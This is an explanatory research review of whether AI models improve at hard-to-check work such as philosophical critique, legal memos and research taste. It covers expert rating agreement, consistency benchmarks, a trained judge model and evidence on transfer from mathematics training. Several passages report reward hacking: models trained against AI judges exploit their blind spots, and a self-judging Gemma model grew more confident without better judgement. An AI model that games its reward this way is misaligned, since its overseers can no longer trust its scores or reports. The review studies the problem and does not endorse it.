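The colleagues' ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, but they still differed noticeably. To find out why, the team had four people rate 52 critiques and two more rate some of them, all without seeing one another's scores. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a rating only in response to an argument.

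Before the discussion, the raters' average distances from the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069, while GPT-5's was 0.169. The comparison slightly favors the human raters, because each rater's own scores are part of the average.

Cooper had also rechecked most of these ratings before seeing anyone else's. That alone reduced Cooper's distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Some of the original disagreement seems to have come from slips that careful rereading can fix, so the ratings don't seem to be purely a matter of taste. But Cooper's final scores count towards the average, and Cooper could consult AI judges while rechecking, though the benefit from them seemed small.

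Most of the large disagreements between raters came from different readings of the text, but others were about what the critique was entitled to assume. For example, one position calls for the state to mix ethnic groups across neighbourhoods, by relocating households if necessary. The critique's objection is that people have a right to choose where they live. One rater gave the critique 0.13 overall because anyone proposing forced relocation presumably knows this already, while another gave it 0.70.

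A few disagreements came from differing intuitions. In one case, the position was that only interference by others can make people less free, so poverty doesn't. The critique was that someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth are equally unfree to walk. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

Raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. This is the best support for the team's approach, though it's only one case, because we would expect such agreement if people can judge arguments separately from conclusions.

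Other studies have found much less agreement. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 propose counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts such as "friend" and "game". Five people, including three philosophy graduate students, judged whether each of 60 counterexamples was valid. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

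In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates picked the argument they thought more likely to persuade a judge from each of 180 pairs of legal arguments. They agreed on only 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

These figures aren't directly comparable with LMCA's. The law graduates compared arguments that different AI models had written for the same side, and those arguments may often have been close in quality. LMCA contains many plainly bad critiques, which are easier to agree about. Its raters also had a detailed rubric and plenty of practice with it.

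The agreement data show that several people who share a rubric can apply it in much the same way, but not that their shared judgements are right. Four of the six raters work together at Redwood Research, and people who discuss philosophy for years may come to share blind spots as well as standards. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more, particularly about intuitions. A natural next test would be to give the same 52 critiques and the rubric to philosophers with no connection to the project.

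### Checking answers against each other

Researchers can also compare a model's answers with one another, which requires no expert opinion about any of them. Suppose a model puts the chance that a computer program will be conscious by 2050 at 30 percent. Asked separately, it puts the chance that a program will be conscious *and* have legal rights by then at 40 percent. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because the second outcome can't happen without the first. In general,

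P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied rules like this to predictions, where nobody yet knows the right answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists more of them, including these four:

| Rule | What a consistent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy |
| --- | --- |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in different words) |
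| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |

ACCoRD, a benchmark that Cooper and colleagues introduced in 2026, does the same for conceptual questions. Its questions call for either probabilities or preference rankings. Models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated process filtered them. Only the 567 that the researchers also checked themselves count towards a model's score.

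The human check is important because a constraint is valid only if the logic behind it is. Before penalising a model for thinking A more likely than B, someone has to confirm that A implies B. Similarly, people have to check that a theorem written in Lean expresses the intended claim before relying on a program to check the proof.

Consistency is only a partial check. A model that answered "50 percent" to every question would satisfy all four rules in the table without knowing anything. A rule about three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, would catch that model, because its answers would add up to 150 percent instead of 100. But no set of such rules would catch a view of the world that is coherent but mistaken.

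### Definite answers in a disputed field

Decision theorists have disagreed for decades about Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, you can take just a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that one, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, someone who takes only the closed box can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Someone who takes both can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $101,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and the open one adds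 $1,000 either way.

Nobody has an answer key for which theory is right, but some questions about the theories have definite answers, such as what evidential decision theory recommends and how accurate the predictor must be for it to recommend taking one box (more than 50.05 percent in this case). A model that gets these questions wrong is unlikely to be much help in working out which theory is right.

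DTBench, the third benchmark from the Redwood team, uses this distinction. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked independently. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and don't count towards its score. Random guessing would get 40 percent on the scored questions. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had answered 98 percent of them correctly, so DTBench is no longer useful for comparing the best models.

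The Conceptual Reasoning Index weights LMCA at 60 percent and ACCoRD and DTBench at 20 percent each, so it depends more on LMCA's expert ratings than on the two benchmarks with firmer checks. Its estimated ceiling is 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.6, after roughly steady gains by leading models since late 2024.

### Training a judge on the ratings

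Experts can rate enough critiques to test a model, but reinforcement learning can need millions of scores. At ten minutes each, even the 2,140 ratings in LMCA would take about 360 hours. A model trained to imitate the experts' ratings could supply the scores instead, if its judgement were good enough.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an August 2026 attempt to build one. The team started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model, and had it rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. The final rating is the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. For example, probabilities of 50 percent for 2, 30 percent for 3 and 20 percent for 4 give a rating of 2.7.

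Training moved these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If the expert's rating is 4, the model is penalised less for answering 5 than for answering 9. It is also penalised for splitting its probability evenly between 0 and 8, because neither is close to 4 even though their average is.

The team measured the results with a ranking error. Suppose an expert gives two critiques of the same position 0.8 and 0.3. A model that ranks them in the wrong order gets an error of 0.5, one that rates them equally gets 0.25, and one that ranks them correctly gets 0. The team averaged this over many pairs. It also divided the data into training and test critiques in five different ways, and the trained model beat the original on the test critiques every time. For one of the five divisions, the errors were:

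| Passes through the training data | English | Mandarin translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| 12 | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Three passes closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, which remained the better judge. The longer run halved the original model's error in English, although it used fewer training critiques (262 instead of 343). The team tried the longer run on only one split of the data.

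Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original Qwen model gave 29 percent of them a score of 0.9 or higher, and the trained model gave none a score that high. For 42 equally weak critiques written by people, the share fell from 10 percent to 0. Giving lower scores to everything could also produce this result, but it wouldn't reduce the ranking error.

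Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar weakness in Drucker and Mahowald's study. It accepted 60 percent of the counterexamples, while the human raters accepted 32 percent on average. In one case it accepted make-believe without rules as a kind of game, appealing to developmental psychologists and game theorists, while four of the five people rejected the example.

The trained judge might have learned only to distrust the way models write. To test this, the team had the critiques reworded, and the judge kept its advantage over the original model. This rules out memorisation of particular phrases as the explanation. The judge may still rely on cues that survive rewording, such as how specific an objection is, which usually goes with quality but doesn't guarantee it. The Mandarin results were less clear. After three passes, the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five divisions, although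 longer training may fix that.

### Training a model against such a judge

The team has not yet used this judge to train a model to write better arguments, and it expects reward hacking to be a major problem. The Qwen judge rates a fixed set of critiques well, but a model in training would keep producing new ones and be rewarded for any that the judge overrated. GPT-4o-mini also looked like a reasonably safe judge of medical answers until Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against it.

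The closest experiment so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels. A logic program confirmed that each dilemma was a real conflict, where a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The program could not determine which duty mattered more.

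For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then judged every pair itself, in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments it preferred. It was a fair judge to begin with. On a separate set of arguments that people had already rated, it picked the one people preferred in 78.5 percent of the pairs where its verdict didn't depend on the order. The results of training were mixed:

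| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and more decisive, but its moral judgement didn't improve and may have become slightly worse. A developer who checked only whether its verdicts stayed the same when the order changed would have thought the training had worked. The model also used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often, so it sounded more certain while giving fewer reasons and concessions.

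A judge trained on expert ratings might do better. The Gemma model was small, it was judging its own work, and the judge changed along with the writer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't try a separate, fixed judge, and nobody rated the trained model's arguments by hand.

With LMCA, a model can quickly rate a new critique of a position after reading the rubric and the existing critiques of that position with their expert ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that this is fairly accurate, but a model trained to score well with one AI judge may have learned tricks that work on others. So experts would still need to rate a sample of its critiques without knowing which model wrote them. At ten minutes each, 300 critiques would take one person about 50 hours.

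## Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the rest?

Expert ratings are slow to collect and models can learn to fool AI judges, so it would be very convenient if practice on mathematics and programming also made models better at philosophy or legal work. Improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another is called *transfer*. The simplest way to measure it is a ratio:

transfer ratio = gain on hard-to-check tasks / gain on checkable tasks

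If training on mathematics raises a model's mathematics score by 20 points and the grades lawyers give its memos by 5 points, the ratio of the memo gain to the mathematics gain is 0.25.

Todd's forecast requires the ratio to stay well above zero as training continues, though it need not reach 1, because developers can also train models on the harder tasks directly. Ord expects the ratio to be low and to fall as companies rely more on reinforcement learning. On Karpathy's account, skills may carry over from one checkable task to another, but there is little reason to expect them to carry over to tasks that are hard to check. Patel describes AI companies as betting that skills from practice on office software will carry over to a task as different as founding a company. According to *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, whether such transfer happens "remains unclear even after two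 years of trying".

### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 47,000 mathematics examples. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer. The other two learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, one with long reasoning included and one without. The researchers then tested all three on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage or following instructions.

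They calculated the transfer ratio from relative gains, so a score that rises from 40 to 50 counts as a gain of 25 percent. They averaged these gains over each group of tests and divided one average by the other:

| Training | Mathematics score | Score on tasks needing little reasoning | Transfer ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 45.7 | |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 | 29% |
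| Imitating long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.1 | −41% |
| Imitating short solutions | 32.3 | 29.0 | −250% |

The ratio can be misleading. The model with −250 percent kept more of its other abilities than the one with −41 percent, but its ratio looks worse because its mathematics hardly improved and the ratio divides by that improvement. The 29 percent for reinforcement learning also depends mostly on one test of conversational questions, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without that test, it would be about 5 percent.

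The difference between the two kinds of training is easier to trust, because it also appeared among more than 20 existing models. Imitation changes much more of what a model writes than reinforcement learning does. When Huan and colleagues asked for an email telling a boss "I quit", the imitating model's email had 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a mathematics solution.

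Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, were less optimistic about reinforcement learning. They compared 18 open models before and after this training. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained an average of 11.1 points on mathematics tests and 5.8 on programming tests, but lost 0.3 points on tests of legal, medical and financial knowledge. Larger models did no better at carrying their gains over to new subjects.

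These models differed in many ways besides their training subject, so Hu and colleagues also trained their own. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. A model trained on questions from law, medicine and similar fields got better at mathematics but worse at the subjects it was trained on, which suggests the training had not worked well.

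The models' different starting points may explain part of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had only been pre-trained, so some of its gains may have come from learning how to answer questions at all. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which left fewer easy gains.

Neither study tests whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to check, because nearly all of their tests have answer keys, including the legal and medical ones. The tests measure transfer from one subject to another, which could fail even if checkability made no difference.

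### Separating the task from the reward

A model trained on mathematics with a checker differs in two ways from one trained on conversation with a reward model: it practised on different prompts, and it earned its rewards differently. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They used three sets of 5,000 prompts:

- competition mathematics problems
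- questions from the web with known answers, mostly in science and engineering
- open-ended chat requests, such as planning a school science project

For the first two sets, they trained one copy of a model with a checker and another with a reward model. The chat requests have no right answers, so for those they used only the reward model. The reward model scored each whole response without seeing a reference answer. The learning algorithm and the number of passes through the prompts stayed the same.

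The researchers then tested the models on mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME), programming (HumanEval) and open-ended requests. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
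| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The kind of training made little difference to the mathematics and programming scores. Only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts were about mathematics, yet the chat-trained model nearly matched the one trained on mathematics on MATH-500. The share of problems on which the chat-trained model made reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to 20.0 percent, so its improvement wasn't only in how it presented answers.

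Scores on open-ended requests vary much more. High scores required both a reward model and prompts that left room for better and worse answers. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were web questions, but only 4.4 when they were mathematics problems, where there may be little to improve once the answer is right.

Yin and colleagues conclude that training on open-ended requests helps with checkable tasks more than training on checkable tasks helps with open-ended requests. They suggest that a strong reward model may have learned to recognise some aspects of correct reasoning.

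The size of the asymmetry is harder to state. Mathematics training with a checker added 8.2 points on MATH-500 and 25.6 on AlpacaEval, which would give a transfer ratio above 3. That number means very little, because a point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on the other. It is more informative to divide the gain from indirect training by the gain from training directly on the target task. In these experiments, the share of the chat-trained model's gain that mathematics training with a checker achieved was:

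| Starting model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% |

In the other direction, chat training gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 93 percent of the direct gain on MATH-500 and 61 percent on AIME.

The Llama figures are lower, probably because that model, unlike the Qwen models, had already learned to follow instructions. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of the smaller Qwen model's answers ran until they hit the length limit, and mathematics training cut this to 3 percent. Learning to finish an answer is useful, but commercial models already do it, so the Llama figures are probably a better guide to how much those models would gain from more mathematics training.

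The strong transfer from chat to mathematics may not extend to longer training either. These runs roughly doubled the AIME score, to between 11 and 14 percent, but R1-Zero scored far higher in a much larger run, and the experiment doesn't show that chat training could produce gains like that. The smaller gain may come from making a model more reliable at what it can already do, which many kinds of reward could achieve. That would help explain why just 1,000 chat prompts were enough for well over half of the improvement on MATH-500.

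All the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They answered in a single turn with extended thinking turned off, and none worked as an agent. The open-ended scores came from AI judges, which may share preferences with the reward model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the models in the same order but found a smaller difference. On AlpacaEval, it gave the chat-trained model 21.9 and the mathematics-trained one 8.9. Nobody tested whether people preferred the answers, and writing a pleasant reply to a chat request is very different from devising a good legal strategy.

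### Larger models and agents

*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each training stage for a model with 671 billion parameters, and they follow a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the model's AIME score from 59.0 to 74.0 percent. Its AlpacaEval score rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

In the final stage, DeepSeek kept training on checkable tasks and added reward models for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The model's AlpacaEval score then rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and its Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME score rose by less than two points. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that a model needs a reward model to do well on open-ended requests. But DeepSeek trained the reward model on judgements that an AI made using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning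 what that kind of AI judge prefers.

Research on AI agents shows why weak transfer should be interpreted with care. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in five simulated settings: an online shop, a search engine, a household, a Minecraft-style crafting game and a grid of rooms. They trained each copy of a model in one setting and tested it in all five.

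The 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 50.7 points in the setting where it had trained and 3.3 points in the others, a ratio of about 7 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio was about 8 percent. Training in one setting sometimes lowered scores in another. After training in the grid of rooms, the larger model's score in the online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

A program could score all of these tasks, so a lack of checkability can't explain the poor transfer. Xi and colleagues link it to differences in background knowledge and in what the agent can see and do. Transfer was strong within a single setting. Training the larger model on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones by 60 points. So if a model trained on programming doesn't improve at legal strategy, that may be because the two jobs are very different.

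The companies' bet looks somewhat better when an agent trains in several settings. Xi and colleagues found that agents trained in one setting after another learned the new ones while losing little skill in the earlier ones, and that training in a mix of settings gave good results overall. That is closer to what the companies do, though they use thousands of settings rather than five.

### Does extended thinking help with philosophy?

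Companies teach models to reason at length before answering largely through practice on checkable tasks. This reasoning is often called "thinking". If the skill transfers, thinking should also help models judge philosophical arguments. Cooper and colleagues tested this in 2025 on LMCA, a dataset of expert-rated critiques, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* includes a similar comparison from August 2026. The table gives each model's ranking error, where lower is better. In the 2025 tests, random ratings had an error of 0.173.

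| Year | Model | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| 2026 | Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

In 2025, thinking made little difference. Opus 4.1 scored slightly higher with it and Sonnet 4 slightly lower, but the differences were all smaller than each score's margin of error of roughly 0.02. This surprised Cooper and colleagues, who believed longer reasoning could improve the ratings. Their best guess was that companies had trained thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, and that this training didn't carry over to conceptual questions.

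A year later, reasoning cut Opus 4.8's error by 23 percent, but the baseline had changed. In 2025, the models wrote out an analysis of each critique even with thinking turned off, so the test measured what thinking added to ordinary written reasoning. The 2026 baseline had no written reasoning. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the team turned thinking off, asked Opus 4.8 for just a number from 0 to 99, and averaged eight answers. Ordinary written reasoning might account for the whole improvement, so the result doesn't show that transfer had begun to work.

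The result shows that a leading model can now judge these arguments better by reasoning about them, which makes it harder to claim that reasoning helps only on tasks with an answer key. But even a fair comparison wouldn't show that practice on checkable tasks caused the improvement. By 2026, Anthropic could have trained Opus 4.8 on essays, arguments or rubrics as well as on mathematics, and outsiders don't know what it used.

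Reasoning cut the Qwen model's error by only 8 percent, much less than direct training on expert ratings did. The team interprets this to mean that models already have more of this ability than they normally show. If so, a small amount of expert data might bring out skills that seem not to have transferred.

### How much would indirect training cost?

Weak transfer might still be enough if checkable practice is easy to supply in large amounts. In an online discussion of the review *AI in 2025*, one participant guessed that a model would need perhaps 3 to 10 times as many examples to learn a hard-to-check skill indirectly. The guess was about two fairly similar tasks, solving olympiad problems and comparing the clarity of two proofs. The review's author guessed that less than 10 percent of the improvement on checkable tasks carries over to hard-to-check ones. Neither offered data.

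Suppose a model could learn to judge the clarity of proofs from 10,000 expert comparisons. At five minutes each, these would take more than 800 hours. If the first guess is right, training on 30,000 to 100,000 olympiad problems would improve the model's judgment just as much. A program could check the answers to those problems, so the indirect method might well be cheaper.

This reasoning assumes that enough indirect practice eventually reaches the same level, but Yin and colleagues' results cast doubt on that for chat. They tested General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on about 230,000 web questions with known answers, and it scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. A model of the same size trained on only 1,000 chat requests with a reward model scored 34.8. If a multiplier exists for this pair of tasks, it is probably far more than 10. But chat may be a harder target than the clarity of proofs,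 because AlpacaEval partly rewards a style that has little to do with solving problems.

### An experiment that would settle it

A convincing experiment would start with a large model that already follows instructions and can think at length. Researchers would train three copies of it with the same amount of computing power:

- one on mathematics and programming, with automatic checkers
- one on legal memos, with a reward model trained on lawyers' grades
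- one on simple exercises in following instructions, to measure how much comes from learning to present an answer

They would then give every copy and the original model two tests on areas of law that weren't in the training. One would be an exam with an answer key. For the other, the models would write memos, and lawyers who hadn't supplied any of the training grades would grade them without knowing which model wrote each one.

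| Gains of the copy trained on mathematics and programming | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Large on both the exam and the memos | Skills carry over widely, as Todd expects |
| Large on the exam, small on the memos | The lack of a check is itself a barrier, which fits Karpathy's account |
| Small on both | This training is narrow whether or not a task is checkable, which is closer to Ord's view |

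For the memos, "large" should mean a large share of the gain made by the copy trained on memos, after subtracting the gain from the instruction exercises. Researchers should also repeat the tests at several points during training. If the memos stopped improving while the mathematics scores kept rising, the transfer ratio would be falling, as Ord predicts. Researchers would also need to try other pairs of subjects, since law might be unusual.

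The grading would be affordable. If each of the four models wrote 200 memos and a lawyer took 20 minutes to grade each one, one round would take about 270 hours. Access is a bigger obstacle, because few organisations can train a leading model and outsiders don't know what it has already been trained on. In the same online discussion, someone suggested that Claude's progress at Pokémon was a sign of transfer, since, according to the stream of its games, it had never been trained on them. The reviewer had assumed that companies train on any benchmark that attracts attention. An AI company could avoid this doubt by announcing in advance that it will keep one subject out of all its reinforcement learning, and then letting outside experts grade each new model's work in that subject.

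## Are hard-to-check skills improving more slowly?

Models may improve at hard-to-check work through transfer, through direct training on it, or because someone finds a better method. Someone who is waiting for a good AI lawyer cares mostly about how fast all of this adds up. In this invented example, AI masters legal strategy later than mathematics in both of the right-hand columns:

| Level that AI reaches | Mathematics | Legal strategy, if delayed | Legal strategy, if slower |
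| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good student | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Ordinary professional | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Leading expert | 2025 | 2027 | 2029 |

In both cases, AI in 2025 is as good as a leading mathematician at math but only as good as a good student at legal strategy. The delay stays at two years in one case and grows to four in the other, so telling them apart requires results from several dates.

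Much of the evidence in this debate describes AI at a single point in time, so it shows that AI is behind at some kinds of work but not whether it is catching up. Cooper and colleagues quote METR's *Frontier Risk Report* for February to March 2026, which found that AI agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human experts. The report also found, based partly on anecdotes, that agents were exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify and they can try many approaches. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can automate AI research, and Owen (2026) reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the early evidence is that it can't yet.

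Comparing one release with the next isn't much better, because judgement can apparently get worse for one release even if the longer trend is upward. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, a weakness that had seemed to be in the past. Todd mentions a similar dip in creative writing with Claude Opus 4.8.

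### Scores without a common scale

Points on a law test aren't comparable to points on a mathematics test, and the shapes of the trends may not be comparable either. A score out of 100 can't keep growing exponentially, because one that starts at 10 and doubles every year would pass 100 in the fourth year. The length of task that a model can complete has no such limit. A straight line on one chart and an exponential curve on another could therefore reflect the same underlying improvement.

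Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, meaning that the best models get close to full marks and the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes this approach as an early attempt. The index is useful for tracking general ability, but a single number can't show whether one kind of skill is falling behind another.

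The way a benchmark is scored can make a moderate improvement in reliability look like a sudden new ability. Todd reports that on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent by November. If completing a task means getting 30 separate things right, raising the success rate on each from 85 to 94 percent raises the completion rate from under 1 percent to about 16 percent.

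The essay *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes the same effect in a research task given to 12 models released over three years. Measuring partial progress showed a steady trend in what otherwise looked like a sudden ability. The earliest models got so little right that they would have scored zero even with partial credit. So the zeros on Harvey LAB in March may have hidden earlier progress. The 16 percent in November is therefore good evidence that models are improving at legal work, but poor evidence of how fast.

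The evidence on creative writing has a different problem, which is that most of it measures what people like or buy. Todd cites steady gains on Text Arena, where people rate models' writing side by side, and a *New York Times* quiz in which readers preferred AI text to famous authors' writing more than half the time. Todd also reports that about 20 percent of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and these earned about 10 percent of book revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. Sales can rise because books have become cheaper to produce, even if the writing hasn't improved much.

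Benchmarks also favour work that somebody can score. A legal benchmark can include a contract review, but not a lawsuit whose verdict is three years away. According to *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, treating all hard-to-check tasks as one kind is a mistake. One commenter there expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-check tasks. If so, rapid progress on legal memos, which a lawyer can grade in twenty minutes, may be weak evidence of progress on questions where lawyers would disagree.

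### Steady gains in judging arguments

The best record of progress in philosophical argument is the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Cooper and colleagues found that the scores of leading models have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (± 2.1), about 17 points below the estimated ceiling of 91. The best models are already near the ceiling on the decision theory questions, so most further gains will have to come from LMCA and the consistency test.

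This is some evidence against the view that AI improves only where a program can score the answers. It doesn't show that models are improving as fast at philosophy as at mathematics, because there is no common scale for comparing the two.

Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate in about a year, around August 2027. Todd extends the trend since 2023 and expects models to match human experts in the first half of 2028. These forecasts may be compatible, because a test starts to saturate before the best model reaches the ceiling. Suppose the best LMCA score had been 70 in August 2026 and was rising by 10 points a year. It would be 80 in August 2027, when further gains would start to get hard to see, and would reach LMCA's estimated ceiling of 85 in February 2028. The forecasts may also use different trend lines. A trend line that begins in 2023 gives more weight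 to older models.

Epoch AI explains that the ceiling on LMCA scores comes from how closely the experts agree with one another. A model at that ceiling would predict the experts' ratings about as well as anyone could, so the test couldn't show whether the model's judgement was better than theirs. The index also doesn't yet measure how well models write their own arguments.

### Choosing experiments

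In AI research, unlike in philosophy, people can often test a judgement by its results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this to measure the part of research taste that concerns experiments. Its eight research tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent runs it on one processor, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The model has 40 hours of processor time.

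Twenty-four human researchers attempted the tasks under the same rules, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each was the standard for comparison. If the person who made that attempt needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20 to reach the same score, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

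Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores from the same runs, ignoring how long the models took. They counted a deliberately weak solution as 0 and the best human's solution as 1. On this measure, the leading models' performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

So the same runs can show a dramatic speed-up or none, depending on the measure, because progress on a research task usually gets harder as the work goes on. Suppose the best human reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that takes 40 hours to reach 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that reaches 1.0 in that time has a multiplier of 1. The second model's multiplier is twice the first's, but its final score is only 11 percent higher. A company that is short of processors may care more about the multiplier, while someone who wants a result beyond what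 people have achieved may care more about the final score.

One of their other experiments bears directly on the choice between a delay and a slower rate. They took four of the tasks and hid the scoring function, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress:

| Compute multiplier on four tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5.0 | Newer model divided by older |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
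| Scoring visible | 0.14 | 1.12 | 8.0 |
| Scoring hidden | 0.057 | 0.54 | 9.5 |

Hiding the scoring made both models a lot worse, but the newer one's lead stayed about the same. If the multiplier doubles every three months, losing half of it is equivalent to a delay of only three months. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two models and four tasks, and neither drop was statistically significant. The hidden score also still existed, so a model could do well by guessing a sensible measure. In philosophy, people may not agree on one.

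*TasteVal* leaves out much of what makes research hard to check. Scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes, and the models don't choose the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' solutions and found that all of them tuned, combined or modified known methods. None included a newly invented part, but neither did any of the human solutions. The models were worse than people at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human researchers measured how much their results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

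These omissions matter for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures into an existing model of AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. That calculation assumes that AI systems will get better at choosing problems as fast as they get better at choosing experiments.

### Choosing proposals

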